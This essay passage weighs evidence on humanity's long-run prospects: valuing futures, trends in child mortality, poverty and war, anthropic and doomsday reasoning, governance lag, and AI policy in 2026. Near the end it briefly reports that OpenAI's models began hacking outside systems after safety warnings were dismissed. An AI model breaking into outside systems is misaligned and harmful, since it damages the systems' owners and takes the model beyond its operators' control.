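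The way MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value also raises a difficulty. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, so a future worth less than half is worse than a coin toss between the two. Many people would surely prefer the common-sense utopia to that coin toss, and if they are judging which prospect is better, they value that utopia at more than half. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. They suggest that we overrate futures that seem just within reach, just as people imagine that one more success would make their lives nearly perfect and then want something else once they have it.

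According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, in 2022 MacAskill expected a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 1% of its potential. Arguments like those about trade and compromise raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he now says 5–10%. With his illustrative figures, raising the share achieved from 10% to 12.5% would be as valuable as removing every threat to survival, but he is unsure how to bring about such improvements. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he says he has no idea what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. He therefore recommends no particular utopia and instead wants a society with little existential risk and many open options, which could work out where to go next.

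### Whether anyone can know if the future will be good

Some critics think nobody can tell whether the long-run future will be good or bad. Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, argues that two experts could consider every argument and still disagree, because they weigh the arguments by intuition and cannot show whose intuition is reliable. One example is the choice between weighting welfare by neuron count and by the square root of that count, which determines whether total welfare is positive or negative.

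Buhler also suspects that evolution has favoured people who want humanity to grow, whether or not growth is good. In the comments, Cody Fenwick replies that nobody has shown that people inherit such beliefs. Many people also see no moral reason to create extra happy lives, which would be surprising if evolution had pushed everyone towards the opposite view. These objections weaken the suggestion about evolution, but they don't resolve the problem of conflicting intuitions.

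The philosopher Richard Chappell gives the best reply, arguing in the same discussion that nobody can avoid judgement calls. We cannot prove that the universe is more than five minutes old, but it would be silly to suspend judgement about it. He also distinguishes uncertainty from cluelessness. A person can be very unsure which future will happen and still be confident that the good possibilities outweigh the bad.

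Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, answers that when the evidence is this thin, people should give a range of probabilities. They might put the chance that the future will be good at between 30% and 70%, and any single number within that range would be arbitrary. Chappell replies that choosing such a wide range is also a judgement call, and that it leaves people neutral about whether everyone dying would be bad.

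Chappell is right that demanding proof would rule out far too much. But our belief in the past fits everything we observe, while no observation has yet tested anyone's judgement about the distant future. His reply is therefore a better reason for leaning towards optimism than for confidence. People who prefer a wide range can still oppose extinction because it would kill more than eight billion people, but they cannot add that it would prevent a good future.

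## What humanity's record so far shows about its future

Optimists and pessimists both argue from measurements of how human lives have changed over the past two centuries. The long-term trends are mostly good, though many have slowed since about 2015 and some have reversed. The two sides disagree about which trends, if any, are likely to continue.

### Two centuries of gains and a recent stall

In 1800, more than two in five newborns died before the age of five, according to Parrou and Kraus's *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled* (2026). The share was nearly one in four in 1950, one in 11 in 1990 and one in 27 in 2024. But the decline has slowed. According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), the death rate fell by 3.9% a year from 2000 to 2015 and has fallen by 1.5% a year since. The rate would halve in about 17 years at the earlier pace and in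 about 46 at the recent one.

The number of child deaths may even have risen. In December 2025 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research group, projected an increase from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, which Fortune (2025) reported as the first rise this century. The United Nations puts the 2024 figure at 4.9 million, so comparing it with the institute's 2025 figure would show a fall instead. According to UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), the UN's own estimates are not comparable from one year's report to the next either, because statisticians add surveys and revise population figures. Parrou and Kraus report that the latest projections, which allow for deep cuts to health aid, show the decline barely continuing.

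Life expectancy has risen by more than 20 years since 1950 for both sexes, according to Daily Sabah's *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows*. But WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million more deaths than expected from 2020 to 2023, and the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic reversed nearly a decade of gains in life expectancy. It fell to 71.5 years in 2021, according to The New Indian Express' *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag* (2026). By 2023 it was back to 73.3, just below the 73.4 of 2019, though Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026) adds that the number of years people live in good health has recovered more slowly.

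In 2025 the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3 a day, which changed the measured level of poverty but left the long-run trends much the same. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, estimates that about 60% of humanity was below the line in 1950 and about 10% is today, though the early figures rest partly on guesses about how growth reached the poor. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview. But the poverty rate has not changed since 2019. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if poverty had kept falling as it did from 2000 to 2013.

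The share of adults who can read has risen from about one in eight in 1820 to about seven in eight today, according to Our World in Data. Children's reading is a worse sign for the future. *The State of Global Learning Poverty* (2022), a report by several international agencies, estimates that 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not understand a simple text, up from 57% before the pandemic closed schools.

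Deaths in war have changed much less steadily. By about 2011, yearly battle deaths had fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s, according to analysts cited in the news column *Resources*, but they then rose again. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946. Eight were international, up from four the year before. Rustad puts deaths for the year at more than 255,000. In a news release, PRIO, the Oslo institute that published the paper, puts them at 245,000, up from 188,000 in 2024, and ranks 2025 as the third deadliest year since 1989.

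Much of the increase came from attacks on civilians. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports about 76,500 deaths from such "one-sided" violence in 2025, more than five times as many as in 2024 and the most since 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide. Fighting between groups such as drug cartels killed about 14,500 people, the fewest since 2013.

### Has war declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that violence of nearly every kind has declined over the centuries. War was his most disputed example. By his figures, battles killed almost 300 people per 100,000 each year during the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War, and fewer than one in the early twenty-first century. The great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War. Pinker attributes the decline to trade, democracy, international organisations and a growing revulsion against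 violence.

People also saw a decline in war before the First World War. In 1858, 56 years before it began, the historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that this decline "must be evident, even to the most hasty reader of European history", a passage quoted in *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods.

Pinker's statistical critics object that deaths in war are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few enormous wars account for much of the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, so adding the tallest person who ever lived to a group of a thousand people would barely change the average.

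If small wars killed 100,000 people every year, and each year also had a 1% chance of a war that killed 50 million, the true average would be 600,000 deaths a year. But the chance of going 80 years without a huge war would be 0.99^80, or about 45%. People who had lived through those 80 years would put the average at 100,000. If their grandparents had been through a huge war, they would conclude that war had declined dramatically, although the risk had never changed.

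Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist who collected data on wars in the early twentieth century, found that their frequency falls as an inverse power of their severity. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* points out that catastrophic wars are therefore not a separate kind of event statistically, because the same formula describes them and small wars.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts since AD 1 that killed more than 3,000 people each. The distribution of death tolls had such a heavy tail that its average at first appeared infinite. No war can kill more people than exist, so they capped the death toll at the world's population and estimated the average again. The estimate was at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars, because the record is too short to include the worst that could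 happen. They found no trend over the past 500 years, for which the records are better. Large wars seemed to occur at random, at a constant average rate. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb adds that people who look at year-to-year changes in the average underestimate the risk.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count. Pinker divides deaths by the world's population, which makes old wars look worse. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people out of about 240 million, or roughly 5%. The Second World War killed more than five times as many, about 73 million, but out of 2.3 billion, or roughly 3%. Cirillo and Taleb, who found no decline by either measure, object that on Pinker's measure a growing population makes the same number of deaths count as progress. But the share is the right measure of how likely a person is to die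 in a war.

The old figures are also very uncertain. Estimates of deaths in the An Lushan rebellion run from 8 million to 36 million. Historians also group decades of separate campaigns under names such as "the Mongol invasions", which can make past wars look larger than they were. Cirillo and Taleb reached the same conclusions when they varied the death tolls and removed some of the conflicts.

In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to simulate many histories in which the risk of war never changed. Long quiet periods like the one since 1945 occurred often enough in these simulations that the real one could be luck. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend.

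A simpler calculation helps explain why the wait is so long. If a huge war starts on average once in 50 years, an 80-year gap will happen by chance about 20% of the time. That probability drops below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only when the gap reaches nearly 150 years.

To get around the shortage of large wars, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked in *Only the Dead* (2019) at how often states used force against one another, which happens far more often than war. He adjusted for opportunity too, because there are many more countries than there were in 1816, and most pairs of countries have neither the reason nor the means to fight. On this measure, the rate of conflict dropped substantially only once in two centuries, when the Cold War ended. He also did not find that wars had become less likely to grow into very deadly ones. He explains peaceful periods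 by international orders, groups of states that accept the same rules. States within an order seldom fight each other, but states in rival orders do, so a divided world could lose the peace that Pinker describes.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker had already answered an earlier essay by Taleb. He pointed out that his book discusses heavy tails at length and never claims that a catastrophic war cannot happen. He had made a claim about the past, that violence had fallen, and offered explanations that might or might not continue to hold. He also noted that most of the book is about other subjects, such as the declines in homicide, slavery and judicial torture. A single event cannot reverse those trends in the way that one world war can outweigh decades of peace.

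This is a good defence of the book, but accepting it means giving up the part that matters most for the long-run future. If a catastrophic war is still possible, the fall in deaths since 1945 is weak evidence of how probable it is.

Clauset showed only that the data are consistent with an unchanged risk of large wars. If something did make them rarer after 1945, his test would not yet have detected it. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) examined the same kind of data but modelled wars of every size instead of concentrating on the largest. They concluded that wars probably became less deadly from about 1950.

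Both results can be right, because medium-sized wars could have become less deadly while the risk of a huge one stayed the same. Nuclear weapons could have reduced the number of large wars while making the worst possible war far worse.

The recent increase does not settle the matter either. The roughly 250,000 deaths in 2025, in a population of more than eight billion, amount to about 3 per 100,000 people. That is several times the rate Pinker reported for the early years of this century and about a tenth of his figure for the Korean War. The comparison understates how deadly the earlier periods were relative to 2025, because the 2025 total includes massacres of civilians and his figures cover only battles.

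### When to extrapolate a trend

Simple extrapolation often predicts better than expert judgement over short periods. It is most reliable when people know what causes the trend, when those causes will keep operating in similar circumstances, and when no rare event can outweigh all the ordinary ones. The last condition does not hold for war, because one very large war can outweigh all the smaller ones.

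The decline in child mortality is a better candidate for extrapolation because researchers know what caused it. Vaccines alone saved an estimated 154 million lives in fifty years, according to Parrou and Kraus, and clean water, antibiotics and trained birth attendants account for much of the rest of the decline. Covid-19 sharply reduced life expectancy, but most of that loss disappeared within two years. The trend's main weakness is that it depends on conditions such as health aid, and cuts to that aid can slow the decline even though the medicines still work. A pandemic as deadly as the Black Death would also break the trend, and the data since 1950 don't show how likely that is.

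Extreme poverty shows that extrapolation can mislead even without a catastrophe. The world rate fell from 60% in 1950 to 10% today, and if that trend continued, extreme poverty would vanish within a few decades. Mahler instead extends each country's own trend and projects that the world rate will rise to about 15% by 2050. Most of the countries that were reducing poverty quickly have nearly eliminated it, so they can't lower the world rate much further. More than half of the world's poorest people now live in countries where poverty has increased over the past decade.

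Population growth can also raise the world's extreme poverty rate, even if the rate stays the same in every country. According to Mahler, the population is growing by nearly 2.5% a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, and by 0.5% elsewhere. If a fifth of humanity lived in countries with a poverty rate of 45%, and everyone else in countries with a rate of 1%, the world rate would be about 10%. After 25 years at Mahler's growth rates, the poor countries would contain 29% of humanity and the world rate would be about 14%.

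Mahler's figure is also an extrapolation, and peace in Sudan or an economic boom in Nigeria could make it wrong. But it is better than the single global line because it accounts for where poor people live.

A different problem for forecasts of economic growth is that there are very few past centuries to learn from. In *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), the economists Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson used incomes per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 to project the next hundred years. Their model lets growth rates drift slowly and countries move together or gradually catch up with one another. Pooling the countries made the forecasts more precise than treating each separately, but the range of plausible paths was still very wide. The 118-year record contains only one complete century, and because countries influence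 one another, the 113 countries provide far fewer than 113 independent histories.

Small differences in annual growth become large differences in income over 90 years. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, asked economists how fast world income per person would grow between 2010 and 2100. The median answer was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a two-thirds chance that growth will fall between 1% and 3.2%. At 1% a year, income per person in 2100 would be about 2.4 times its 2010 level, and at 3.2% it would be about 17 times.

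A single figure for incomes in 2100 therefore leaves out most of what the data show. These ranges also come mostly from periods in which civilisation kept going, so they contain little information about extinction or global collapse.

### Why survivors always see a safe history

Humanity's survival so far is poor evidence that it is safe, because no one would be alive to record an extinction. If a thousand planets had intelligent life and 990 of them lost it, the inhabitants of the other ten would all have a perfect record of survival, as would the inhabitants of a thousand planets that had never been in danger. This is called *observer selection*, because the evidence reaches only people in a position to see it.

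The size of the distortion depends on how many people the catastrophe would have killed. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 5%, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be less than 2%, while at 1% it would be about 45%. If billions of people would have survived a war and could have looked back on it, the record is strong evidence against the higher figure. But if a war would have killed everyone, every living person would see a history without one, whichever figure was right.

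The same problem affects the study of asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (*Anthropic Shadow*, 2010) argue that people will underestimate the frequency of disasters large enough to have prevented them from existing, especially recent ones. Some evidence avoids this bias. For example, an impact on the Moon leaves a crater whether or not anyone on Earth survives the same period.

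John Leslie objected that survival can still call for an explanation. He imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty sharpshooters, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have noticed any other result, but would be foolish to conclude that there was nothing to explain. The sharpshooters probably missed on purpose. Similarly, a very long survival is more likely if the risk was low, so it seems to be some evidence of safety, though philosophers disagree about how much. Correcting for the fact that only survivors can look back seems to change estimates of natural risks only slightly, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found. The correction could be much larger for new technologies, which have existed for only a few decades.

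### Gott's formula

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of German politics, so he assumed that he was seeing the wall at a random point in its existence. On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that between a quarter and three-quarters of its life had passed. If a quarter had passed, the wall would last for another three times its current age, and if three-quarters had passed, for another third of its current age. Gott therefore gave even odds that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

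Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993). For 95% confidence, he assumed that the present lies somewhere between the first 2.5% and the last 2.5% of the total. At the early end, 97.5% of the total is still to come, which is 39 times as much as has passed. At the late end, the remaining 2.5% is 1/39 of what has passed. So

past/39 < future < 39 × past

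*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. Gott's formula therefore gives our species a 95% chance of lasting between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, with the remaining 5% split equally between shorter and longer. By the same reasoning, the probability of extinction in the next hundred years is 100/200,100, or about 1 in 2,000. That is far below Ord's one in six for existential catastrophe, though people often treat Gott's argument as pessimistic.

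The formula assumes that people know nothing useful except the age of the thing. This is rarely true. It would give a 50-year-old woman a 95% chance of living for between 1.3 and 1,950 more years, which is absurd because we know how long people live. To make this point, the physicist Carlton Caves listed 24 dogs, picked the six that were more than ten years old, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not reach twice its age. The formula gives even odds, but Gott declined. The lifespans of past states are also a better guide to how long a state will last than the formula is.

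Humanity has no comparable record of earlier technological species, so the objection is less decisive here. But a method that uses only our age does not distinguish a century with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases from a century in the Stone Age.

The answer also depends on which age goes into the formula. Using the age of the genus *Homo* instead of our own species makes both figures ten times as large, 51,000 and 78 million years. Industrial civilisation is about 250 years old, which gives a range of 6 to 9,750 more years. All these ranges could be right at once, since industry might end long before people do. However, the formula provides no way to choose between these ages when the question is whether modern civilisation will survive.

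### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed a related argument, known as the doomsday argument, in 1983, and Leslie developed it in his 1996 book. It is based on numbers of people instead of years. Demographers estimate that somewhat more than 100 billion humans have been born so far. The method is to treat each of us as if we had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live, and then work out how likely we would be to come so early.

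Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either 200 billion people will live in total, or 200 trillion will. Before considering birth order, someone gives the smaller total a probability of 1%. If there are 200 billion people, the chance of having any particular place in the order of births is 1 in 200 billion. If there are 200 trillion, it is a thousand times smaller. Bayes' rule, which says how to update a probability on new evidence, then gives the smaller total a probability of

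(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99) = 91%

This reasoning makes an early end probable, even if it seemed unlikely before, without any evidence about weapons or diseases. In the same way, a person who holds raffle ticket number 7 has reason to think that the organisers sold dozens of tickets rather than millions.

The result does not give a date. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, another 100 billion births would take nearly 800 years. If the population shrank, as in Jones's Empty Planet, those births could take far longer.

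Some critics say the raffle is an unfair comparison, because nobody drew us from a collection of all past and future people. An ancient Roman using the same argument would have expected far fewer people than have since been born. Defenders reply that any method based on chance misleads a few people. If everyone who ever lives assumed that they were not in the first 5% of births, 95% of them would be right.

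It is also unclear who belongs in the count. Including Neanderthals changes the numbers slightly, while including future digital minds could change them enormously. If our descendants become too different to belong in the same group as us, the argument supports only the prediction that the group will end, which might not be a disaster.

Another objection removes the effect completely. Your existence may be evidence that many people exist, since a larger population gives more chances for you to be among them. Bostrom called this the *self-indication assumption*. In the example, it multiplies the odds of the larger total by a thousand before birth order is considered. Birth order then divides those odds by a thousand, so the probability of the smaller total returns to 1%. The same assumption cancels the correction for observer selection, so survival again counts as ordinary evidence of safety.

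This has a consequence that few people find acceptable, which Bostrom illustrated with a "presumptuous philosopher". In his example, physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother with an experiment, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule that avoids both this conclusion and the doomsday argument, so it would be rash to change a forecast by a factor of a thousand because of either.

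### What would settle the dispute over trends

Some of the arguments about health and poverty can be tested soon. If growth continues at the rates of the past decade, the World Bank expects more people to be extremely poor in 2030 than in 2026. If the number instead falls well below 811 million, the stall in poverty reduction will look more like the effect of a pandemic and a few bad years. A poverty rate near 15% by 2050 would show that the long decline depended on a group of countries that had already grown out of poverty. For child mortality, the test is whether the yearly decline returns to about 3.9% or stays near 1.5%, preferably using figures from a single report for all years.

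The dispute over war will take longer to settle, and the two sides would first have to agree whether to count total deaths or deaths per person, and whether to include massacres and famine. Braumoeller's approach could give the earliest answer, because states threaten and use force much more often than they fight major wars. If a smaller share of those clashes, including those between rival blocs, turned into wars over the next few decades, that would support Pinker's view that something has changed. A new war that killed tens of millions would be strong evidence against it, though Pinker never ruled one out.

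If no such war happens, the peace will count as a trend sometime in the twenty-second century, by Clauset's calculation. Even then, the peace would not rule out a small risk of a much larger war. If the risk of nuclear war were 0.1% a year, humanity would have an 87% chance of avoiding one for 140 years, but a 63% chance of having at least one within a thousand years.

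## Whether governance keeps pace with science

The risk of nuclear war or an engineered disease depends partly on how well people govern the technology behind it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a sensible planner spends on safety as soon as the benefits justify the expense. Real governments usually act later. Many pessimists think this delay is getting more dangerous, because people gain power from science faster than they learn to control it.

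### Haldane and Russell

The best-known early exchange on this question took place soon after the First World War, in which the biologist J.B.S. Haldane had fought. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, Haldane (1924) considered the objection that "man armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches". He doubted that anyone would stop research, because capitalists profit from it and it gives competing nations an advantage.

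Haldane thought that greater power would force people to govern themselves better. Idealists had preached against war for centuries with little effect. Then chemists and engineers made war so destructive that governments formed the League of Nations. He believed that applied science makes injustices worse until ordinary people can't bear them and end them. He accepted that it might take "another world-war or two" to convince the majority that they needed world government, and that such a war might delay that government by a couple of thousand years. He concluded that the future was hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers".

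The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied within the year in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (Russell, 1924), arguing that science helps powerful people get what they want but makes nobody kinder or more self-controlled. He compared humans to dogs, which inherited a wolf's appetite and overeat once food is easy to get. People inherited a taste for rivalry, and industry gave them far more to fight with. Railways and the telegraph made very large organisations possible, but nearly all were national, so they worsened the rivalry between nations. Russell's only hope was that one group, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world and set up a government that would be cruel at first and milder later.

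Haldane and Russell were both partly right. A second world war did come, as Haldane thought might be necessary, and governments founded the United Nations after it, though not a world state. The world has since avoided a third world war without the single ruler that Russell thought it needed. But people can learn from a disaster only if they survive it, which limits Haldane's mechanism as well as the correction of mistakes that Pinker and Deutsch trust in.

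### Why rules arrive late

In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn argued that machines and materials usually change before the laws and customs that depend on them, and that the two fit badly until the laws and customs change too. He called this delay "cultural lag". His main example was factory accidents in the United States. By about 1870 machines were injuring many workers, but judges still applied rules from the days of small workshops, which made it hard for injured workers to win compensation. States did not begin to pass lasting compensation laws until about 1910.

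Sometimes, however, regulation leads technology. In 1970 the US Congress required a 90% cut in the main pollutants from new cars, which manufacturers did not yet know how to achieve. They developed the catalytic converter to comply.

Acting early enough to prevent this lag is difficult, for a reason David Collingridge gave in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and by the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. This problem is known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, and cars are an example of it. In 1900 a government could easily have restricted them, but nobody could have foreseen smog, suburbs or more than a million road deaths a year. Now that everyone knows about these effects, restricting cars is much harder because whole cities depend on them.

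Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can cheaply modify or abandon if they turn out badly. This is good advice for power stations and transport systems, but it is less useful for a technology that could do irreversible harm the first time someone misuses it.

Scientists and governments can sometimes act before a new technology causes harm. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that moved genes between organisms. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them when the danger proved smaller than feared. Early action was easier because only a few laboratories could do the work and most of them depended on public money.

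### What accumulates and what people can undo

Delays in making rules matter more because rules may not last, whereas scientific results mostly do. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that in mathematics, "once a theorem is proven it stays proven". A law protects people only while officials enforce it, and the next government can repeal it. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on the risks of AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that federal agencies had completed every step due within 270 days. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, six months after that report.

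The contrast between science and governance is not absolute, because people also accumulate knowledge about governing, such as how to run a secret ballot, and engineers can forget how to make things. But a government that knows how to hold a fair election can still choose not to.

Data on democracy show that institutions can lose decades of gains. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, uses the judgements of thousands of experts to score countries' elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the average country's score peaked in 2012 and has since fallen to its 1995 level. Weighted by population, the average peaked in 2003 and by 2025 had fallen to its 1978 level.

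| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Countries becoming less democratic | 12 | 44 |
| Share of people living in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share of people living in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |

The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in more than 50 years. The score for Congress's ability to restrain the president fell by a third in a single year, though the scores for elections held steady.

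The share of people living in autocracies depends heavily on a few large countries. India has nearly 18% of the world's population, so its move from democracy to autocracy accounts for most of the rise from 50% to 74%. Countries are almost evenly split, with 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Decline can also be reversed, since 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed.

Democracy is also an imperfect measure of how well a society handles technology, since an autocracy can sometimes ban a dangerous product faster than a democracy can. But autocrats can hide their failures. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors detected the fallout. Pinker and Deutsch expect progress to continue because critics can expose mistakes and voters can remove bad leaders. By V-Dem's count, freedom of expression got worse in 44 countries in 2025,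 compared with 7 in 2005, which weakens one of the main reasons for their optimism.

### How to measure the gap

Scientific power and the quality of government have no common unit, so researchers cannot directly measure the gap between them. One indirect measure is the time between an early warning about a hazard and a serious rule against it.

| Hazard | Early warning | Rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
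| Gene-transfer experiments | 1973, biologists raise concerns | 1976, US research guidelines | 3 |
| CFCs (ozone-destroying chemicals) | 1974, chemists predict the damage | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945, first use | 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 |
| Smoking | 1950, large studies link it to lung cancer | 2003, global tobacco convention | 53 |
| Leaded petrol | 1924, refinery workers die | 2021, last country stops selling it for cars | 97 |
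| Asbestos in Britain | 1898, a factory inspector reports harm | 1999, full ban | 101 |

The most recent hazards have the shortest delays, partly because a hazard that scientists discovered in 1974 cannot yet have a delay of 97 years and hazards that still have no rule are left out. Governments have therefore sped up less than it seems. The delays also depend on the end date chosen. Counting only to Britain's first asbestos rules, in 1931, would shorten the asbestos delay from 101 years to 33.

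A fairer test would list hazards when scientists first identify them, whether or not a rule follows, and then apply the survival analysis that Scheffer and colleagues used for states. This analysis would estimate how likely a rule is in each year after the warning, and could include hazards that still have no rule.

Even a reliable figure for the delay would not show how quickly the technology changes in the meantime, so governments could respond faster than ever and still fall further behind. If a technology's power doubles every *d* years and a rule arrives *L* years after a warning, the technology is by then 2^(L/d) times as powerful as it was at the time of the warning. It is twice as powerful after a 13-year delay if the doubling time is 13 years, but 16 times as powerful after a four-year delay if the doubling time is one year.

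### Where governance caught up

Some of the greatest successes came during the Cold War, when rivalry between nations was as intense as any Russell had described. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union proposed eradicating it in 1958, and both superpowers supported the World Health Organization's campaign. Health workers traced each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it, and the last natural case occurred in 1977.

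Smallpox was eradicated more than 180 years after Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that vaccination worked. The Soviet government also grew the virus as a weapon, even after signing a 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspectors.

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of governments acting on a scientific warning. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of CFCs, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Production of the chemicals the treaty covers has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

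The record on nuclear weapons is less clear. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason so few countries have them, along with American promises to defend allies and the difficulty of making fissile material. But the nuclear powers have not disarmed, and North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003.

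No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a taboo against using them, while others credit the fear of retaliation. Luck has also played a part. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Even if the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, eighty years without one would not be very surprising, so this record is weaker evidence of good governance than the end of smallpox.

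In the ozone and nuclear cases, fairly few companies or states controlled something essential, such as chemical plants or enriched uranium. Outsiders could also check what others were doing. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. No small group controlled the spread of smallpox, but the disease caused a visible rash and the virus had no animal host in which it could persist unnoticed.

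Most of those involved also gained more than they lost by cooperating. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. States that gave up the option of nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power.

AI shares some of these features. Only a few companies can train the most powerful models, and they depend on scarce chips. But once a company publishes a model, anyone with enough computers can copy it. No instrument can detect a dangerous training run from another country the way air samples can detect CFCs. The most capable AI also has no obvious substitute, so a country that holds back may lose money and military power. Bostrom's easily made weapon would be even harder to govern because it would have no bottleneck.

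### AI in 2026

AI is now the clearest test of whether governments can keep up. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases, and estimates very roughly that each cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. In November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined.

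The main American response during the same six months was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". The accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will keep to self-regulation.

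The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Fifteen American companies had already made voluntary safety commitments in 2023. The new commitments are more specific, but three years later a company still faces no legal penalty for breaking them.

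The 32-to-nil comparison exaggerates science's lead over governance, because theorems are not hazards and AI is probably advancing faster in mathematics than in most other sciences. The European Union also has a binding AI law. But the danger has grown too. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

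International rules are weaker. In February more than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, signed a declaration on AI in New Delhi that MeriTalk describes as non-binding. In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi asked for more cooperation on safety and Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

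US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The talks look a little better when compared with the nuclear precedent, because Washington and Moscow did not set up their hotline until 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima and only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both.

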